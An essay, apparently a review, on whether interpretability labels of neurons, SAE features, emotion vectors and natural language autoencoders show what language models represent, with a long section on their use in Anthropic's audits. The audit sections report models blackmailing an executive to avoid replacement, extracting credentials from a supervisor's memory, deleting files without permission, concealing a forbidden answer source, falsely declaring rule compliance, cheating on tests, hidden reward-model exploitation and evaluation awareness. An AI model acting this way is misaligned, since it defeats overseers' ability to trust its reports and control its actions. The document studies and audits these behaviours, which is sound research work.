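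AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways. First, a judge that saw only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though random text makes this test easy, as it does for SAE features. Second, they ablated a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could undo. The description therefore predicted activity well enough for the rest of the network to use the prediction, which no detection score can show. Third, a model used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word-pieces.

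The sparsity figure came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured it in 23 models. With the same 2.9 per cent limit on the rise in error, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per word to about 286,000. In the model Goodfire had tested, the share kept was about 18 per cent, rather than 7.8, once one expert that is always active was included. Even if every neuron had an excellent label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand one prediction.

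In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one purpose of this research was to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. Average error on ordinary text is a poor guide to such cases. If a weak activation mattered only on one unusual request in a million, switching it off would hardly affect the average.

A network with clean neurons may still have superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the MLP blocks, partly because interference everywhere would cause too much noise. Linsefors, who also worked on VPD, adds that the method found fewer active pieces in those blocks than there are neurons. This view would fit the results on changes of basis, which also support labelling neurons in those blocks but not single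 positions in the residual stream.

### A neuron that adds "John"

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applies output-based description to neurons. A neuron in a transformer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. For example, a neuron with the vector (−1, 0) and an activation of −3 adds (3, 0). Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens to find which words a neuron's addition promotes.

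One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce the word "John" in two unrelated cases, when naming the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when naming the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to combine computer security with the Bible, but it contributes the same word to the output in both cases.

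Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

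In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) test whether such neurons, chosen by both their inputs and their outputs, are useful for detecting harmful text and for steering. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. The result fits the descriptions, since steering depends on what a neuron adds, and we can read that from its output vector. Detection depends on when the neuron is active, which we can't read from that vector.

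The "John" neuron also shows a limitation of describing neurons by their outputs. A hacker's tool and a Gospel author share only a name, so the neuron's output is about the word and not about either John. This describes what the neuron adds well, but it doesn't explain why the neuron is active in these two cases or show whether the model was representing the Bible.

### Concept words in functional descriptions

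"Directs attention to recent words" and "copies what came next last time" describe operations without naming any topic. Most of the other descriptions in this section still contain concept words. The J-lens gives "spider", a neuron adds "John", and a value-like feature is tied to a country. These words now describe what a unit writes or what later layers look up, rather than the text that activates the unit.

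A functional description has advantages over a top-context label. From "supplies the country that later layers look up", a reader can predict the new capital, language and continent in the swap test, which isn't possible from "active on texts about France". A functional description can also replace a long list of unrelated contexts with one effect, and it includes the use claim, which a top-context label leaves open.

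Someone like Egan could still call "France" a gloss on a mathematical account of what the directions do. The swap results don't refute that view, since we could in principle describe them as changes to numbered outputs. But that description would be a long list of number pairs, and we couldn't use it to predict the model's answer to an untried question, such as one about China's currency. We can predict that answer from the word "China", because we know facts about China that the model has also learned.

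Researchers also have to decide which of a feature's effects to mention. A heart makes a noise as well as pumping blood, but we call only the pumping its function because of what pumping contributes to the body. Removing a feature changes every logit a little, and the feature's effects differ between contexts. To pick one effect as what the feature does, a researcher needs to know what larger task the feature contributes to. Kästner and Crook propose studying the organisation of the whole system, which is one way to find this out, but it requires much more than a list of promoted words.

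Output-based descriptions are weakest for concepts like deception. A model that answers a question about France will often write "France" or "Paris", so the effect of a "France" unit is easy to recognise. A model that deceives someone writes a plausible falsehood, usually without the word "deception", and the words it does use depend on the subject. A unit that helped it do this would probably resemble a pointer-like feature, with scattered effects on individual words. To see what those effects had in common, we would need to know which statements were false and whether the model had the information to answer truthfully.

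## Labels in audits of deployed models

A developer can audit a model before release by looking for dangerous tendencies and their causes. Auditors mostly study the model's behavior, but some also record which labelled units are active during that behavior. Anthropic reported doing this in its 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. Auditors want to know what a model is aiming at or hiding, and a label such as "deception" seems to show this.

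### Searching transcripts with labels

Anthropic first used labels to decide which transcripts to read. It chose SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and sampled transcripts from the later part of the model's training. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a comparison set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. Anthropic discarded groups in which the feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People then read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

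In one transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its task was scored. The model eventually found the grading criteria. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing this.

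For this kind of search, a label only has to be right often enough to save reading time. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, and anyone who opens the first transcript can see that the model looked for the grading criteria. The second case depends more on the label, because emptying the files solved the task and the feature is the main sign that anything was wrong. Anthropic infers that the model represented ignoring the restriction as morally wrong. But the feature might instead have been active because the user was likely to be upset, and we can't determine which from its label.

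### A feature for risky code

In a third transcript, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model didn't have the necessary credentials. When it reported this, the user replied that the model had managed to do it before. The model then searched for credentials in several places and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading that memory. The label fits this transcript well as an input claim.

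Predicting what the feature does from its label is much harder. If the feature promotes risky code, amplifying it should make the model search harder for credentials. If it makes the model more cautious, suppressing it should make the model take more risks. Anthropic tried both changes on this transcript, and each reduced the search. With the feature suppressed, the model didn't consider inspecting the program and carried on by ordinary means. With the feature amplified, it often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

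Anthropic suggests that at low activity the feature makes the risky action more salient, and so more likely, while at high activity its negative associations trigger a refusal. In some other transcripts, moderate amplification did increase the misbehaviour, until refusals replaced it at higher strengths. Of the directions Anthropic had found for emotion words, the ten most similar to the feature were all for negative, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". This fits the explanation but supports it weakly, because even those three had cosine similarities of only 0.13 with the feature.

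The label "unsafe code" covers both code the model might write and code it might refuse to write. An auditor who tested only one steering strength could therefore have concluded that the feature causes misbehaviour or that it prevents it, depending on the strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's steering grids are meant to expose this problem. The feature's effect may also change with further training. Anthropic ran these experiments on earlier versions of the model, and it found that the effects of single features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

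### Desperate, calm and peaceful

The directions for emotion words come from work on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations over the stories for each word and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied a lot in emotionally neutral texts. They call the results emotion vectors.

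An emotion vector could be responding only to emotional vocabulary. One test of this used messages that differed only in a number, such as the dose of Tylenol that a user had taken for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Since the rest of the wording stayed the same, the vectors must have reflected what the dose meant.

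*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, describes an experiment in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The model reads that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

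Other vectors had less predictable effects. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail. As with the feature for risky code, we can't predict these effects from the labels.

The desperation vector was active on an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet. It was also active later in the model's own reasoning, peaking at the passage about how little time was left and the choice of blackmail, so its activity alone didn't show whose desperation it was tracking. Sofroniew and colleagues separated the two cases using messages for which a fitting reply would have a different emotion from the user's, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. They measured the emotion vectors' activity at the end of the user's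 message and again just before the reply. The two sets of measurements were weakly correlated, at 0.11. The measurements just before the reply better predicted the vectors' activity in the reply, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for the earlier ones.

The same vector can stand for different people's emotions, and where it is active in the text is an imperfect clue to whose. For example, when a cheerful user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was elevated on the user's own words, although the user expressed no fear. When Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the characters' emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that recorded the assistant's mood throughout a conversation. They describe the vectors as tracking whichever emotion matters for the text at that point, and they don't claim that the model feels anything.

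Anthropic found that steering Mythos Preview toward calm can make it less safe, although the blackmail result might suggest the opposite. The test used real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. Anthropic cut each session off just before that action and let the model continue under steering. The vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while those for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" made them less likely.

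Anthropic's explanation is that the positive emotions made the model less likely to stop and think, and that thinking made it notice the risks. Even without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active on average before destructive actions than before pauses for thought in similar sessions. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they used different models and different kinds of misbehaviour. But someone who had learned from the first that calm reduces blackmail would have guessed wrong about the second.

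### Descriptions that rebuild activations

A one-word label leaves out most of what an auditor wants to know, so Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs). In an NLA, one model (the verbaliser) describes an activation in words, and another (the reconstructor) rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both as copies of the model under study and train them together to reduce the reconstruction error, as in an SAE but without the sparsity penalty. They report that the rebuilt activations explained 60% to 80% of the variance, which means the reconstruction error was 20% to 40% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

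The training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. Only a penalty that keeps the verbaliser close to its earlier way of writing encourages it to be readable, and nothing rewards it for being truthful. Suppose an activation comes from a text about Paris, and the verbaliser calls it "a letter posted in Paris". If the reconstructor uses "Paris" and ignores "letter", the invented detail does not lower the reward.

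The descriptions are readable mainly because the verbaliser learns to imitate written examples before its main training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced these examples by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases. In early experiments without it, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

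The two models might also have developed a private code, so that a description meant something to the reconstructor that people couldn't see. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they apparently depended on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions contain many false details. One, for a rhyme about a rabbit, quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of nearby words were more often true. On average, deleting a true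 claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to show whether any particular claim was true.

We can check these claims against the text. The claims that matter in an audit, about what the model was planning or suspecting, are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they tested in other ways.

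In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and later found such examples. This strongly supports the descriptions, because the researchers had looked for these examples on the basis of what the descriptions said.

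The researchers also edited descriptions. In one test, they told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that it would earn a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one activation, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This suggests the description had captured something the model used. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through the public version of the model.

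The largest test used a model whose odd behaviour had a known cause. Researchers had earlier trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fake documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They had then trained it to exploit 47 of these preferences, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover the cause of the behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), without access to the training data, auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, while those without one succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

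SAEs didn't reliably help in this game. They gave auditors a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive that connected the recipes with the other habits. The NLA's descriptions sometimes included the motive, but its verbaliser had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fake study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a verbaliser could in principle add inferences of its own to what an activation contains. A correct diagnosis is useful to an auditor either way, but someone who wants to know what that particular activation represented needs to know whether the description came from the activation or from the verbaliser.

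### Suspecting a test

Auditors have a special reason to look inside a model that suspects a test, because it may behave better than it would otherwise. This is called evaluation awareness. A model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but it might also suspect one without writing so. Researchers looked for signs of this in NLA descriptions:

| Model | Material | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
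|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | a test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |
| Mythos Preview | automated audits | 7.6% of the model's turns |
| Mythos Preview | coding sessions inside Anthropic | about 0.3% of the model's turns |

The model did not mention its suspicion in the first test, or in most of the 7.6 per cent. The figures for the two models aren't comparable. For Opus 4.6, the researchers sampled 50 words from each transcript and counted the whole transcript if even one description showed signs of awareness. They regard the result as a way to compare tests, not as a measure of how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

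Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the signs changed when the belief should. As the table shows, the signs were more common in tests than in real use. They became more common when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness, and less common when they steered it away. When Claude rewrote exam questions to look like ordinary requests, the signs became rarer or stayed as common as before.

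These checks are good evidence that the descriptions track something connected with tests, but weaker evidence that they track the model's belief that it is being tested rather than the topic of testing. Rewriting an exam question as a chat message makes a test less likely, but it also makes the text stop looking like an exam, so a description that tracked only appearance would have changed in the same way. In a separate sample of 50 coding sessions, the NLA flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The concept was present in those sessions, but the model had no reason to think that anyone was testing it.

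Anthropic also built a probe for Mythos Preview from the difference between average activations on prompts that called a situation a test and on prompts that described the same situation without calling it a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the NLA. Anthropic is more confident about the transcripts where both gave a strong signal.

To test whether such awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic built three similar vectors, for recognising a test, being under observation and acting differently when observed, and suppressed them in an early version of the model. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. It became noticeably more willing to help with harmful requests, and it followed harmful system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) somewhat more often. The average score for deceiving users rose slightly, but no transcript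 scored above 4 out of 10. Even with the vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Control vectors, such as one for the difference between a train arriving and leaving, had smaller effects or none.

An auditor can conclude that the model's good behaviour in tests depends partly on something these vectors carry, whichever of two explanations is right. The more obvious one is that the model behaves better when it suspects a test. The other is that the prompts that describe tests may also describe suspicious requests, in which case suppressing the vectors could make the model less wary of users. That would also explain why the largest change was in its willingness to help with harmful requests.

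### From a concept to an attitude

Someone who says that a model suspects it is being tested is claiming more than that the concept of a test is active. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) divides this further claim into two steps. The first step goes from concepts to a proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The second goes from the proposition to an attitude toward it, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument.

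Chalmers calls the study of such attitudes propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim, he proposes, is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the record might contain the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active SAE features might contain "chess", "queen" and "winning" in all three cases, without distinguishing the goals from the judgement.

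In research that Chalmers describes, Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to find which name belonged with which country. Together the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but the researchers had to choose the kinds of proposition in advance. They also knew which propositions were true, as researchers do in Othello, so they could train probes for something like belief. It's less clear how they would train a probe for goals, because they would first need examples in which they knew the model's goals.

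Chalmers adds that some labels may not name a concept the model is using. A feature labelled "sycophancy" is active when a model flatters its user. But people can flatter without thinking about flattery, and the feature might likewise be part of a habit of flattering rather than a goal.

Chalmers thinks that giving up talk of beliefs and goals would make us miss general patterns, even though an account of a system's algorithm may predict its actions better. Egan made a similar objection to Stich. Chalmers also doesn't think that auditors must first decide whether the system has a mind. We can say that a language model "represents" and "aims" in the same undemanding sense in which a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for 70.

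Even in this sense, an active "deception" unit is compatible with several attitudes. They lead us to expect different things elsewhere:

| Why the unit might be active | What else we would expect |
|---|---|
| The model is reading about deception | The activity fades when the subject changes, and the model's own statements stay honest |
| The model expects someone else to deceive | It checks that person's statements or warns the user |
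| The model has registered that its own answer conflicts with the evidence | The activity begins at that answer, not before |
| The model intends to deceive | The activity begins before the false statement, and the model also misleads people in other situations where this serves the same goal |

Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum whose answer is 491, using a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. It answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the answer. Partly because of this timing, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. They then estimated which SAE features had contributed to the answer. The model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it used the tool, and this influenced its final answer more than the tool's result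 did. An auditor who saw only the word "deception" next to the answer could easily have reported that the model lied.

### Behaviour as evidence for beliefs and goals

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that looking inside a model can establish its attitudes without a wide study of its behaviour. Researchers usually list requirements for a belief, then check whether some internal state meets them. Herrmann and Levinstein, for example, require the states to be mostly true, be consistent with each other, work across different subjects and guide what the model does. Some probes for truth have failed such requirements. One trained on positive statements did not work on statements containing "not". Later studies of larger models found directions for truth that generalised better.

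Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet all four requirements and still not be a belief. It might be what philosophers call an acceptance, a proposition that someone treats as true for a purpose. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while preparing his defence, whatever she believes. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one situation to another, while an acceptance can change with what is at stake. To tell them apart, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see how the state changes. Training a probe to separate true sentences from false ones doesn't do this. The same doubt applies to evaluation awareness, since a model might act on the assumption that it's in a test without believing it.

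It is similarly unclear when a label shows that a model has an intention. When Opus 4.6 wrote the rhyme about a rabbit, NLA descriptions at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. After researchers edited the descriptions to fit "mouse", the model used "mouse" or "house" as its rhyme about half the time. This is evidence of a plan in some sense. But Friedman and Duede discuss work by Williams, who points out that an intention normally involves commitment, and that rival rhymes can go on influencing a line after a model seems to have chosen one. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep backup plans, so this influence doesn't rule out an intention. They would look at how the model handles plans in many settings rather than rely on a single example.

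Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, put more trust in internal evidence. According to Friedman and Duede, the paper holds that several philosophical theories imply that language models have internal representations, but that it is still unclear whether a model's representations of truth guide its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein note that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to the models' internals. Friedman and Duede answer that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what a model wants.

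Friedman and Duede are right that one activation in one transcript can't establish an attitude. The steering results support them, since nobody could have predicted from the label "unsafe and risky code" that both changes would reduce the search for credentials. But auditors can't rely on behaviour alone. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a system may act differently when it detects observation, and Mythos Preview became more willing to help with harmful requests once Anthropic suppressed the vectors for evaluation awareness. Anthropic also reports that steering Sonnet 4.5 with the "desperate" vector made it cheat more on programming tasks that were impossible to pass honestly. Its written reasoning sometimes stayed composed as it cheated, so an auditor who read only that reasoning would have missed the cause.

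### What auditors can conclude

If an auditor has only a label and a high activation, she can conclude that the transcript is worth reading and that it probably contains something that often accompanies the concept. She can't conclude that the model believes, expects or intends anything, or predict what will happen if she suppresses the unit.

An auditor can draw stronger conclusions with more evidence. In one session that Anthropic describes, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted it without disclosing its source. It also widened the margin of error, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

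The conclusion here that the model concealed something is based on its actions and written reasoning. Features labelled with cheating and avoiding suspicion were active at moments consistent with concealment, but an auditor could reach the same conclusion without them. The features add the most evidence about the broad search at the beginning. None of the worrying ones was active when the model wrote it, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the search was an accident.

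That inference can fail because an SAE may have no feature for what the auditor is looking for. In another session, the model was told not to modify any test files, but it deleted one and didn't report this. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the grading of the task, yet Anthropic found no SAE feature for grading and suspects that its SAE was too small to have learned one. An inactive "deception" feature therefore doesn't rule out deception unless the auditor has shown that the feature activates in comparable cases of known deception.

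Agreement between methods also has limits. In a session where the task forbade macros (small automated scripts), the model used them anyway and added a line of code declaring that it hadn't. The NLA described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. The code shows that the declaration was false, and the motive in the description is plausible, but Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader affected what the model wrote here. An auditor could report a false declaration and a suspected motive. Before reporting the motive as the cause, she would have to change the part of the activation that the description refers to and see whether the false line disappears.
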